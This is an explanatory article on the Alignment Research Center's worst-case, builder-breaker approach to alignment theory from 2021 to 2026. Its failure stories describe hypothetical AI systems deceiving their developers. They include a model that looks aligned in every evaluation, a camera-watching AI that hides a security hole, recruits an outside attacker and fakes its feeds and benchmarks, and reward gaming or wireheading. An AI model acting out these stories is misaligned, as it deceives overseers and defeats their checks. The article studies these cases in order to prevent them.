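# Worst-case theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center: the method, its rationale and its development from 2021 to 2026

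## The alignment problem ARC works on and what "worst case" means

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mostly theoretical research on AI alignment. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, founded it in 2021. For ARC, the alignment problem is how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and keep trying once they are more capable than the people overseeing them.

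Most alignment researchers test a proposed technique on existing models to see how well it works. ARC's researchers first try to describe a plausible situation in which the technique would fail badly. If they can, they drop or change the technique, usually before anyone has written code. This standard comes from theoretical computer science, where it is called worst-case analysis.

### Intent, and egregious misalignment

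In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano defined alignment, or more exactly "intent alignment", as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns the AI's aims, not its skill. If an assistant tries to book the right flight but gets the date wrong, that mistake does not make it misaligned. It would be misaligned if it deliberately booked a different flight and reported that the first one was full.

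In the same interview, Christiano said it was fair to compare a misaligned AI to a bad employee, provided the listener also imagined a society in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and there are ten such employees for every human. People who discovered the problem late would have nobody else to give the work to, and the systems already doing it could stop them from taking it back. ARC says on its website that it expects today's machine learning techniques to lead to severe misalignment if scaled up far enough, though practitioners may adapt in time.

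ARC concentrates on what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. The term does not cover biased answers, clumsy refusals or invented citations.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a guess at the next word. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. They then run gradient descent, in which a program works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss on a batch of examples, shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times. In later stages of training, the network often attempts whole tasks and receives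 a score, called the reward, which training tries to increase.

People don't write the resulting procedure by hand, and they can't simply read it off the parameters afterwards. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist who visited ARC in late 2025 writes that observers can see a model improve at its tasks during training without knowing how it does them, whereas a programmer can break an ordinary program into its subroutines.

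The loss depends only on what the network does on the training inputs, so two networks with the same loss can behave differently on other inputs. Suppose the training data are three pairs of numbers, in which 1 should give 1, 2 should give 4, and 3 should give 9. The functions x² and x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit these pairs with a loss of zero, because the added part is zero at 1, 2 and 3. But at x = 4 they give 16 and 22, and at x = 10 they give 100 and 604. More data would rule out the second function, but other functions would still fit. How a network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data is called its generalisation. Researchers have observed that large networks often generalise well, but a low training loss does not guarantee it.

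The gap is harmless enough with numbers, but two language models could also behave identically throughout training while having different goals. One might be helpful because helping is its goal, while the other has a different goal and has worked out that it can achieve it only by behaving well whenever its developers might be checking. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the example of an AI that simply wants people to deploy it as widely as possible. It would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If gradient descent happened to produce that goal in a sufficiently capable model, further training would reinforce the change and might make the model smarter without ever correcting the goal.

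Christiano describes a second route to the same outcome, which doesn't require the model to have long-term ambitions. Developers find some bad behaviour, build a training environment that penalises it, and train the model until the behaviour disappears. The model may have learned not to behave that way, or it may have learned to avoid the penalty. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour as long as the developers catch every instance, but to different behaviour once they miss some. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second lesson look more likely.

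This argument concerns which models training can distinguish. It does not establish that training will produce the deceptive model, and Christiano himself writes that it is unclear whether scaling up current methods would make models robustly seek reward. The outcome depends on the data, the network's design and which solutions gradient descent tends to reach first, and nobody has been able to check this in models much more capable than present ones.

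More testing is of limited help. The physicist's account of ARC gives the example of a model that evaluators have run on many random inputs, establishing that it does something harmful at most once in a million. That rate is far too high if billions of people may use the model for years. The account's example of an adequate guarantee is a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, which no developer could run enough trials to confirm. And if the model can distinguish a test from real use, its test results may not show how it behaves in real use, however many trials are run.

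### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

ARC also asks that a solution be competitive, meaning that the resulting system costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned system a less careful developer would make. The extra cost is called the alignment tax. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid egregious misalignment by building nothing, or by building a system too weak to deceive anyone, but that would be of little use if somebody else built the capable version.

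*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report by the ARC researcher Eric Neyman, gives a figure for "little". Neyman considers running a second computation alongside training to work out why the network behaves as it does. If that computation takes as long as the training itself, the tax is 100%, and a $100 million training run costs $200 million instead. Neyman calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Mike Winer, another ARC researcher, writes of a "manageable" tax in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) but gives no number.

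Doubling the cost is small compared with a catastrophe, but it may still be large for a developer with competitors. Christiano told Filan that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in roughly a year. At that rate, a 100% tax puts the careful developer about a year behind. Some companies might accept that tax, or governments might require all of them to bear it. A method that multiplied the cost by a hundred would fail ARC's test, however safe it was.

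### Worst case and average case

Computer scientists mainly judge an algorithm either by its average performance on the inputs it is likely to receive or by its performance on the input it handles worst.

Sorting a list shows how far apart the answers can be. The simplest form of the quicksort algorithm compares every other item in the list with the first and makes two piles, one of smaller items and one of larger. It then does the same to each pile. On a list of 1,000 different numbers in random order, the piles are usually reasonably balanced, and sorting takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the list is already in order, the first item is the smallest, so one pile is empty and the other holds the remaining 999. The same thing happens in every later round, so the total is 999 + 998 + … + 1, or 499,500 comparisons, about 45 times the average.

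Another algorithm, merge sort, cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results. It needs at most 8,977 comparisons to sort 1,000 items, whatever their initial order.

Unlike the figure of 8,977, the figure of 11,000 holds only if lists arrive in random order, and they often do not, because people keep files sorted. Showing that quicksort fails a worst-case standard is also easy, because one bad list is enough and nobody needs to survey the lists that users have. The drawback is that a worst-case standard can rule out an algorithm because of an input that never occurs. Programmers routinely use versions of quicksort and are content with them.

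ARC applies the same reasoning to AI training. The algorithm is now a training method, and the input is a possible fact about what networks learn. For example, a method might reward a model whenever human raters approve of its answers. Large networks trained this way might acquire the same goals as the raters, or they might learn to predict what raters will approve of and produce it for as long as this serves their own goals. An experimental researcher would try to find out which of these is true, or how to make the first more likely. ARC's researchers assume the second and ask whether the method still produces a system that is safe to use. If it does not, they count the method as broken and look for another. ARC calls this alternation between proposing and refuting its builder-breaker method.

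The analogy with sorting is imperfect. A mathematician can prove the bound for merge sort because the possible orderings of 1,000 items form a definite set. Nobody can list all the possible facts about neural networks, so ARC considers only the plausible ones, and which facts are plausible is a judgement that can be disputed case by case. ARC therefore cannot prove that a training method works in every possible case. The most it could say is that capable people had tried hard to describe a plausible way for the method to fail and had not managed to.

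ARC studies the worst case without predicting that it will happen, so it can reject a training method that would have worked well on the networks people actually build. ARC acknowledges on its website that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". The advantage is speed, since its researchers can go through many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

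### The organisation

Christiano's *Announcing the alignment research center*, dated 27 April 2021, introduced ARC as a new nonprofit focused on intent alignment. Christiano had left OpenAI at the end of January and was at first ARC's only member. At OpenAI, according to METR's page on him, he had led the research behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a paper on training AI systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour, which is the method in the example above. Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton later joined as researchers. Hilton had also worked at OpenAI. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he has a background in pure mathematics and a doctorate in set theory.

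For a time ARC also housed an evaluations team, ARC Evals, which tested what existing models could do. In March 2023 Beth Barnes of that team published details of its dangerous-capability tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The plan to separate from ARC dates to 19 September 2023, according to the index of announcements kept by the team, now called METR. The team took that name on 4 December 2023 and announced that it was becoming an independent nonprofit. METR's evaluations are better known than anything ARC has done since, and readers sometimes credit them to ARC, but they are not part of ARC's theoretical agenda.

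Christiano led the theory work at the start. He later went into government, and his personal website lists posts as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he still advises. Hilton was ARC's executive director until 2026, when Christiano returned to that position and Hilton became vice-president of research. The group has stayed small, and its staff page names five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Visiting researchers stay for about ten weeks. The physicist who visited in 2025 found that ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, where a day's work meant arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard over a combinatorics problem.

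### Stages of the agenda

Most of the dates below come from the *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* index on the forum LessWrong, where ARC's researchers post much of their work.

- **2021:** the founding of ARC (April) and the builder-breaker method.
- **December 2021 to March 2022:** eliciting latent knowledge, from ARC's first technical report to the results of a prize contest.
- **November 2022 onwards:** heuristic explanations and mechanistic anomaly detection.
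- **September and October 2024:** low probability estimation.
- **November 2025:** the matching sampling principle, in a report on work done over that year.
- **2026:** the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest, and Christiano's return as executive director.

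## The builder-breaker method as set out in 2021

In March 2021, about a month before he announced ARC, Christiano described his way of working in an essay called *My research methodology*. He wanted competitive training algorithms for which nobody could tell "any plausible story about how they lead to egregious misalignment". The names "builder" and "breaker" came at the end of that year, when ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge presented the method as a dialogue between two characters. Christiano takes both roles in the earlier essay.

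### The loop

The researcher starts with an unaligned benchmark, a simple training algorithm that a developer might use without worrying about alignment. They then propose a safer algorithm, which has to compete with the benchmark. Next they look for a failure story, an account of how the proposed algorithm could produce an egregiously misaligned system or become uncompetitive. They rule out the algorithm if they find even one plausible story.

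The first versions of these stories are usually vague, so the researcher adds detail about exactly what the network learned, what it does and why nobody notices. If the story still makes sense, the researcher has to repair the algorithm or find another. If the details contradict each other or something known about the world, the researcher can discard the story.

A third possibility is to add an explicit assumption about the world and rule out every story that violates it. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with aligned AI could do about as well for themselves.

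The next step depends on where the researcher is stuck. When Christiano has no story against a class of algorithms, he looks for one that defeats the whole class. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more precise, because a precise algorithm is easier to attack. When every algorithm looks broken, he uses the accumulated stories as a list of difficulties that any new algorithm must handle.

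A commenter on the essay pointed out that programmers already automate a similar loop, called counterexample-guided search. Suppose a computer has to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers. It tries "return the first number", which the pair (1, 2) refutes. It then tries "return the second number", which (2, 1) refutes. The next candidate has to work on both pairs, and "return the first if it is larger, otherwise the second" does. In symbols, the computer is looking for an x such that P(x, y) holds for every y. For Christiano, x is an alignment algorithm, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. Unlike Christiano, the computer can often prove that no counterexample remains.

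He named two outcomes that would count as success. One was a precise algorithm with no known failure story, which he would then implement and test. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks this good at 25–50%. If one were found, he still expected some years of failed attempts to break it, and far more practical work than the theory had taken.

The other "victory condition" is a general story about why alignment may be impossible. If every algorithm fails and the researcher has no new ideas, they try to combine the failure stories into one. The result might be a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable, or an extra assumption that any working approach would need. It would fall well short of an impossibility theorem, because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough to prove one.

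### Human feedback and the hacked cameras

Christiano's first example is an AI that sees through cameras and acts by controlling motors. Developers train a generative model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good each future looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. In use, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video people would like best.

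The failure story assumes that the generative model understands the world better than the people watching the videos. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to the viewers. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. Since a fiction can look better than any future the AI could bring about, the search selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video.

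Christiano thought such a thing was likely eventually, though far from certain, and might take a long time. For his purposes, it was enough that he could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world. To check this, he suggested adding concrete details to the story. For example, the developers might want the AI to design a computing cluster. The AI chooses configuration files with a security hole that no human reviewer would recognise. It then sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks the developers use to measure the cluster's performance.

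Another commenter replaced the viewers with goblins to make their position easier to imagine. The goblins want a human-level AI to assemble furniture and reward it for every finished piece they see, but they lose track of objects that go out of sight. The AI learns to switch off the cameras and drag in finished furniture from the office next door, and the goblins reward it and conclude that it can make furniture by magic.

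### Iterated amplification and information no assistant can reach

If human raters miss things, an obvious fix is to give them an AI assistant that could warn them about consequences of a plan that they had overlooked. Iterated amplification is one way to train such an assistant. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to AI assistants. Developers then train a stronger assistant to reproduce the combined answers, and repeat the process. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, is a related approach.

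This handles the hacked cameras only if the assistants can find out what the generative model has learned. In Christiano's next story, they can't. The AI is trained on an enormous amount of video, and gradient descent searches through many possible models of physics until it finds one that predicts the video well. That model also predicts things no camera shows, such as what code is running on somebody's computer. Those predictions are valuable and have no close substitute.

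Amplification works by dividing a task into pieces small enough for an assistant. Here the task is to find and justify the model of physics, which gradient descent did over a whole training run. That work took far more computation than the trained AI can do when answering a question, and it produced too many intermediate results for the AI to store in its weights. An assistant therefore can't redo the work in pieces or look the pieces up.

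If the developers refuse to use a model they can't check, they lose to competitors who use it. But if they use it, they may choose a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras, and amplification gives them no way to detect this.

### Imitative generalisation and the model that thinks in atoms

In the next proposal, developers use training to search only among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from aligned assistants, instead of finding an incomprehensible model and then trying to question it. They look for a model that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the data.

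Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Every husky in the labelled photographs happens to be on snow, while some huskies in the unlabelled ones are on grass. Two descriptions fit the labelled photographs equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half". An ordinary network may well learn the second, though a person would find the first far more plausible.

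Barnes's scheme uses that human judgement directly. Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling photographs, and let each photograph xᵢ have the label yᵢ. The search looks for the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any photographs, and the other term measures how well a person following them would predict the labels. Asking people about every possible z would take too long, so developers train networks to imitate people's answers. If people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, and the two predict the labels equally well, the description scores higher by log 1,000. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the new photographs, including those of huskies on grass. Barnes calls the scheme "more of a research proposal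 than an algorithm", partly because much of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

For the AI with cameras, z would be an account of the world that a person could understand and use to predict the next pixel of a video. With luck, the person could also use it to determine whether anyone had hacked the camera.

In Christiano's failure story, a model predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people and the rest of the world are made of. Suppose the training data is also easy to read from the simulation, for example from the simulated memory of the developers' computer. The best z then contains the physics and the procedure for reading out the data. To be useful for oversight, it would also need a kind of dictionary matching arrangements of atoms to people, cameras or thieves.

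An account that includes the dictionary scores lower under the formula. The physics already predicts every pixel, so adding the dictionary doesn't change the second term. But it lowers P(z), because a longer account makes more claims, each of which could be wrong. The search therefore returns the version without the dictionary, and a person who has that version can predict the whole video without knowing whether the camera shows what really happened.

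One reader of *My research methodology* asked why the developers would not notice that they couldn't answer the questions they cared about, and have the AI search again. They might well notice, but they would still need a score that favours a correct dictionary over one that merely sounds right, and if they gave up on the model they would be uncompetitive again.

Christiano found that his story was impossible as told, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He described this as a chance to "breathe a temporary sigh of relief". The relief was temporary because a realistic AI would have to model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but could still use concepts that were lower-level than human ones, or concepts that were simpler but alien. The dictionary would then be missing for the same reason as before. Christiano judged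 that this revised story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation.

The revision also shows how hard it is to rule out a failure story. The breaker can often swap an impossible detail for a possible one, so the builder has to show that the underlying mechanism can't occur. Many people objected that real networks won't simulate atoms or deduce theorems from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed that real networks will be messier, but he knew of no alignment scheme that works because real networks are messy. He thought a technique that fails on a simple, capable model would probably fail on a complicated one too. But he accepted that a builder may reject a story if the model in it is too weak to matter.

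### How plausible a story has to be

Everything in the method depends on the word "plausible". The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo raised this in the comments on *My research methodology*, where he set out five standards that developers might apply before they are satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. Naive alignment: they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
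3. Worst-case alignment: they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: they can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Kokotajlo expected many AI companies to stop at naive alignment, and those with large, respected safety teams to reach the typical-case standard. He placed Christiano at worst-case alignment but doubted that the position was stable, because a loose notion of plausibility would turn it into ordinary paranoia and a strict one would move it back towards the typical case.

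Christiano replied that he saw no important difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, and no need to draw a firm line between them. Over time the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. He treated the security mindset as the same process with a later stopping point. A researcher who has looked for a failure story for a while without finding one can ask why none seems possible and try to turn the answer into an argument.

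Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked the more practical question of when a story is strong enough that the researcher should drop an algorithm. He recalled that people had doubted early on, around 2016, whether amplification could translate between two languages using people who each knew only one of them. Shah saw the later story about unreachable information as mostly a clearer statement of the same objection, so he asked why Christiano had kept working on amplification.

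Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, which is a low bar. By his own account, he could always tell a story about how amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had moved into applied work in the meantime, and he saw no clear boundary between changing an algorithm a great deal and replacing it. Under the rule that one story is enough, a researcher therefore learns that the current version is inadequate, but not whether to patch it or abandon it.

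Shah also worried that a breaker could always win with the same generic story. In this story, developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every case they checked but fails in that circumstance, which later arises and leads to disaster. The story is consistent with everything known about the world, and it applies to every algorithm.

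Christiano accepted it as a starting point. He would then ask what the rule of thumb is and why it leads the model to kill people. He would try to describe a particular model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, and then try to refute his own story by showing that another model would do better in training or be easier for gradient descent to find. If the story survives several rounds of this, he counts it as plausible. He can't work out the details down to a billion parameters, so at some point he has to stop and use his judgement.

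Shah did not dispute that, but said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions. This is a weakness in a research method, because two careful people could follow the same steps and disagree about whether an algorithm had failed, with no experiment or proof to settle the disagreement.

### What the method loses by ignoring probabilities

Alignment researcher Abram Demski describes the procedure as a cooperative game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker guards against trusting a bad plan, and the builder guards against giving up on a good one. Early in the game, plans and objections are informal. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical fault, the players have made progress, since a simpler objection should have ruled out a hopeless plan.

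Demski warns that outsiders easily mistake a breaker's objections for forecasts. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research may conclude that researchers are sure AI systems will "wirehead", meaning seize control of their own reward signal. The breaker claims only that rewards alone can't rule this out. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the AI doesn't do it.

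In the worst-case version of the game, any counterexample counts, however improbable. Demski argues that the game works with probabilities too, provided the builder states them as assumptions. Suppose a plan works as long as at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With 10 coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is a decimal point followed by some 300 million zeros, and the builder can ignore it. A worst-case player who took "any counterexample" literally would reject both plans. Christiano's requirement that counterexamples be plausible would presumably allow the plan with a billion coins, but it sets no numerical threshold.

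Demski also does not let the builder dismiss improbable counterexamples one at a time. Ten thousand different failures, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, can add up to a serious risk, and one strange counterexample may indicate many more like it.

Alex Turner, who commented on Demski's essay, thought the game could lead researchers badly astray. Each time they accept a speculative danger as a constraint, they rule out more designs, and they may end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example is a network that first learns by imitation and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. A breaker says the network might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that such a network would not begin with a detailed model of its own training, so the earliest rewards might attach to its concept of a diamond, and the motive to game the reward might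 never develop. He admitted that this could be wrong, but he wanted researchers to find out which training conditions make it true before they discard ordinary reinforcement learning for something far more complicated.

Demski replied that a builder is free to answer an objection with an experiment. He also admitted to a bias against doing so, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's networks to much more capable ones. A large enough network might contain, by chance, some part that already models the training process. Turner then conceded that his complaint was about how he had seen people play the game, not about its ideal version.

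Under Christiano's 2021 procedure, the builder can rely on Turner's conjecture only by stating it as an explicit assumption about the world and defending it for future models as well as present ones. This protects against misplaced confidence in small experiments, but a researcher may spend years designing around a danger that a few months of experiments would have shown to be unlikely.

### From stories to definitions in cryptography

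When asked whether a method like this had ever worked, Christiano pointed to cryptography. For most of its history, some people designed ciphers and others broke them. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, calls this a "cat and mouse" game. According to Christiano, modern cryptographers started out by telling a story about how somebody might learn something about a secret. Such stories only gradually developed into formal definitions.

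One of those definitions is semantic security. It requires that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message should learn nothing useful from it beyond its length. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* gives a formal version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Pr[A(e, |m|, c) = h(m)] ≤ Pr[B(e, |m|) = h(m)] + 1/kᵈ

Here m is the message, |m| its length, c its encrypted form, e the public encryption key, and h(m) any fact about the message. A and B are efficient algorithms, but only A is given c. For every A there must be a B that guesses h(m) almost as well. For every positive d, the gap between them must be no more than 1/kᵈ once k, which usually corresponds to the length of the key, is large enough.

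With this definition, one argument can rule out a whole class of ciphers. Suppose a cipher always encrypts the same message in the same way, and a spy knows that the message is either "attack" or "defend". The spy encrypts both words with the public key and sees which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. The spy is then always right, compared with half the time without the ciphertext, so every cipher of this kind fails to meet the definition.

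Cryptographers now put the definition first. *On the use of dynamical systems in cryptography* (2024) lists a rigorous definition of security as the first step in solving any cryptographic problem. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits definitions with changing the field more than new algorithms or proofs did. By that standard, the 2021 method came before alignment research had the definitions it needed. Time alone will not supply them, because people invent definitions rather than find them in nature, as Rogaway (2012) argues in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*.

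Christiano conceded much of this in *My research methodology*. A theorist who thinks an algorithm will fail on a network of two dense clusters joined by two links can, if challenged, write down every point and link, but nobody can describe a story about the world that completely. He still considered this mostly a difference of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole network. He could also specify the important parts of some of his own stories exactly, such as the formal language in which an imagined AI reasons and the order in which it searches for proofs. He added that few people had tried this approach to alignment, so the informal stage had not necessarily lasted longer than usual.

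Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of cryptographic software, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the comparison, citing practical systems that had failed despite careful analysis. Christiano replied that people who build such systems often give security a low priority, and that someone with some theoretical training could usually describe attacks that a given security proof does not cover. He had not worked through the cases in detail, and said that doing so might make him more pessimistic. He was also unsure how far the comparison holds, because a cryptographer defends against attackers who already exist, while an alignment researcher is trying to avoid creating one.

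## Why demand a worst-case solution: the view of difficulty behind the method

A method that drops an algorithm over one plausible story will drop some algorithms that would have worked, so it needs a justification. Christiano gave his at the start of *My research methodology* and in his replies to objections. He did not number his premises, but there are roughly six:

1. Nobody can yet predict what large networks will learn or how they will generalise, and most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on those facts.
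2. Egregious misalignment is so far from what developers want that they should be able to avoid it whatever the facts turn out to be.
3. It is quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it typically behaves.
4. An algorithm that has to work in every case has to work in simple or extreme toy cases, so researchers can spend much of their time on those.
5. An algorithm designed against a very wide range of imagined cases has a good chance of working on future AI systems that nobody has foreseen.
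6. People who attack a theoretical problem usually either solve it or learn why they can't.

These are mostly reasons for searching in a particular way, and none of them implies that alignment is likely to fail. A messaging app's designer assumes that an eavesdropper copies every message, without believing that anyone will, because a design that is safe against that eavesdropper is also safe without one. Christiano made the same distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who is far more pessimistic. Christiano wrote that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier ones.

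### Ignorance about what networks learn

The claim of ignorance was easy to defend in 2021, and Christiano used it against pessimists as well as optimists. In the 2022 reply he wrote that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", because society had put very little effort into it. He thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, was little evidence that no such formula exists.

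Christiano agreed that ignorance can also be a reason to run experiments, and he wanted experiments and theory to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, in which case only empirical work would matter. Experiments might also turn up facts that make alignment easier. And even with a good algorithm on paper, people would still have to measure some quantities. A theorist might show that aligned training costs more by some bounded factor without knowing whether the factor is 1.01 or 101. On a $100 million training run, the first would add $1 million and the second $10 billion.

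Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that developers must get alignment right the first time a failure would be irreversible. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that developers can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. He worried that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thought they would therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning about the highest-level questions.

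This supports developing methods before the facts are known, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence. If experiments show that networks never learn a certain kind of goal, stories in which they learn it stop being plausible, and the worst-case standard becomes easier to meet.

### Whether egregious misalignment is avoidable in every case

The argument depends most on the second premise, which also drew the sharpest exchange. Christiano had originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid whatever the facts. Yudkowsky found this bizarre because he thought they agreed that such misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything, such as the number of paperclips. He feared that a newcomer at an AI company would read "strange" and conclude that a big model trained on human ratings is safe unless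 somebody adds unusual code to it. He thought nobody could write even a skeleton of code that avoids the failure.

Christiano reworded the sentence and explained his point with an analogy. Suppose a user worries that unzipping a malicious file will make the computer record every keystroke and send them all to a remote server. Careless code may well allow this extreme failure, but a programmer can prevent it by writing the unzipping code correctly, whatever turns out to be true about how compression works. A failure can therefore be the default and still be avoidable in every case, though he added that this does not make it easy to avoid.

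He also rejected part of Yudkowsky's argument, saying that even if optimising for almost any goal ends in catastrophe, people's actual attempts to build useful AI need not. Another commenter drew a comparison with bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would fall down at once, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished bridges will stand. The reply was that this relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI. A third person asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had exact models of them.

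Christiano did not expect worst-case guarantees for every problem. Asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he said his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" A heavy enough load will bring down any bridge. A program that searches for ingenious ways to kill its author seemed different to him, because somebody must have made an avoidable mistake in designing it. One reader objected that the same is true of someone who pulls the pin from a grenade and sits on it. Christiano answered that it is a substantive claim to say people can run the AI and still prevent the failure. His intuition that they can did not depend on any particular fact about networks, so he thought a solution might not depend on one either.

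If Yudkowsky is right about the default, the worst case is close to the ordinary case. Demanding a worst-case solution then rules out little of value, because few of the rejected algorithms would have worked. If AI development turns out more like modern bridge-building, engineers will remove most of the hazards as they go, and ARC's standard may rule out many workable designs. Neither view settles whether a worst-case solution exists. Christiano judged that question from what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and he said it would be crazy to be confident on that basis.

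*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) is a small test of whether a training method can be safe regardless of how networks tend to generalise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its training, then pursues it in new situations where it is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, while the alternative studied in the paper minimises the largest expected regret. Regret is the best reward available in a situation minus the reward the agent gets.

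Suppose an agent earns one point for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top corner in 9,999 of 10,000 training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner averages 0.9999 points, so average reward barely favours an agent that looks for the cheese. But in the remaining maze the corner-runner's regret is 1, the highest possible, while the cheese-seeker's is 0. A method that minimises the largest regret rejects the corner-runner because of that single maze.

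The paper proves that, in the limit of idealised training, minimising the largest regret is robust to this failure, while maximising average reward is not. In its experiments, current versions of the regret method did better than average-reward training. They still sometimes produced the wrong goal, though the more advanced versions did so less often. So demanding a worst-case solution is not necessarily hopeless. But minimising regret only helps if the reward is correct in every maze, and the reward is no longer correct when an AI hacks its cameras.

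### Fast rejections and toy cases

Failure stories save time when an algorithm is bad, but one commenter pointed out that a good algorithm has to survive every plausible story. The commenter suspected that nobody can establish this without understanding the algorithm's behaviour in detail, which is the slow work the method was supposed to avoid. They also worried that solutions that work on toy models often fail on practical ones.

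Christiano replied that both advantages last as long as the algorithms keep failing, which he expected to continue for a long time. Researchers could move quickly until they had an algorithm that worked in all the toy cases and for which failure stories were hard to find. He left open how close they would then be to something that works in reality, but suspected that they would have "the right basic shape of an algorithm". In effect, he conceded that the method's speed comes from rejecting algorithms and that the last stage could be as slow as ordinary research.

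Toy cases also bring back the complaint that the networks in Christiano's stories are nothing like real ones. He replied in part that a bigger, messier network is more likely to have a desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. Suppose people have a 99% chance of understanding each component of a network, independently of the rest. They will understand all of a 10-component network about 90% of the time, but all of a 1,000-component network only about once in 23,000 times. A safety method that has to check everything therefore gets harder to apply as networks grow.

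The people making this objection need an example of a scheme that fails on a simple network but works on a complicated one. If such schemes are common, ARC's method will discard them at the toy stage. Christiano thought it more likely that a scheme would work on simple networks and fail on complicated ones. In that case, the breaker will find the failure later, and ARC loses only some time.

### Surprises, and the record of security proofs

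Christiano's forecasts from 2021 show why he wanted an algorithm that does not depend on what future AI looks like. He told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that within 10 years AI systems would do most of what people do, much faster, and take over most jobs, rising to about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. He guessed that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete, and that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month. Someone who thinks such AI is as likely to arrive after 40 years as before then can't plan for one particular kind of network. The reply to Yudkowsky contains a related warning that a person who bets on one specific way for alignment to be easy will probably pick the wrong one, even if alignment does turn out to be easy.

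But an algorithm that works in every case researchers have imagined may still fail in one they haven't. For this reason, the track record of cryptography made Wei Dai pessimistic.

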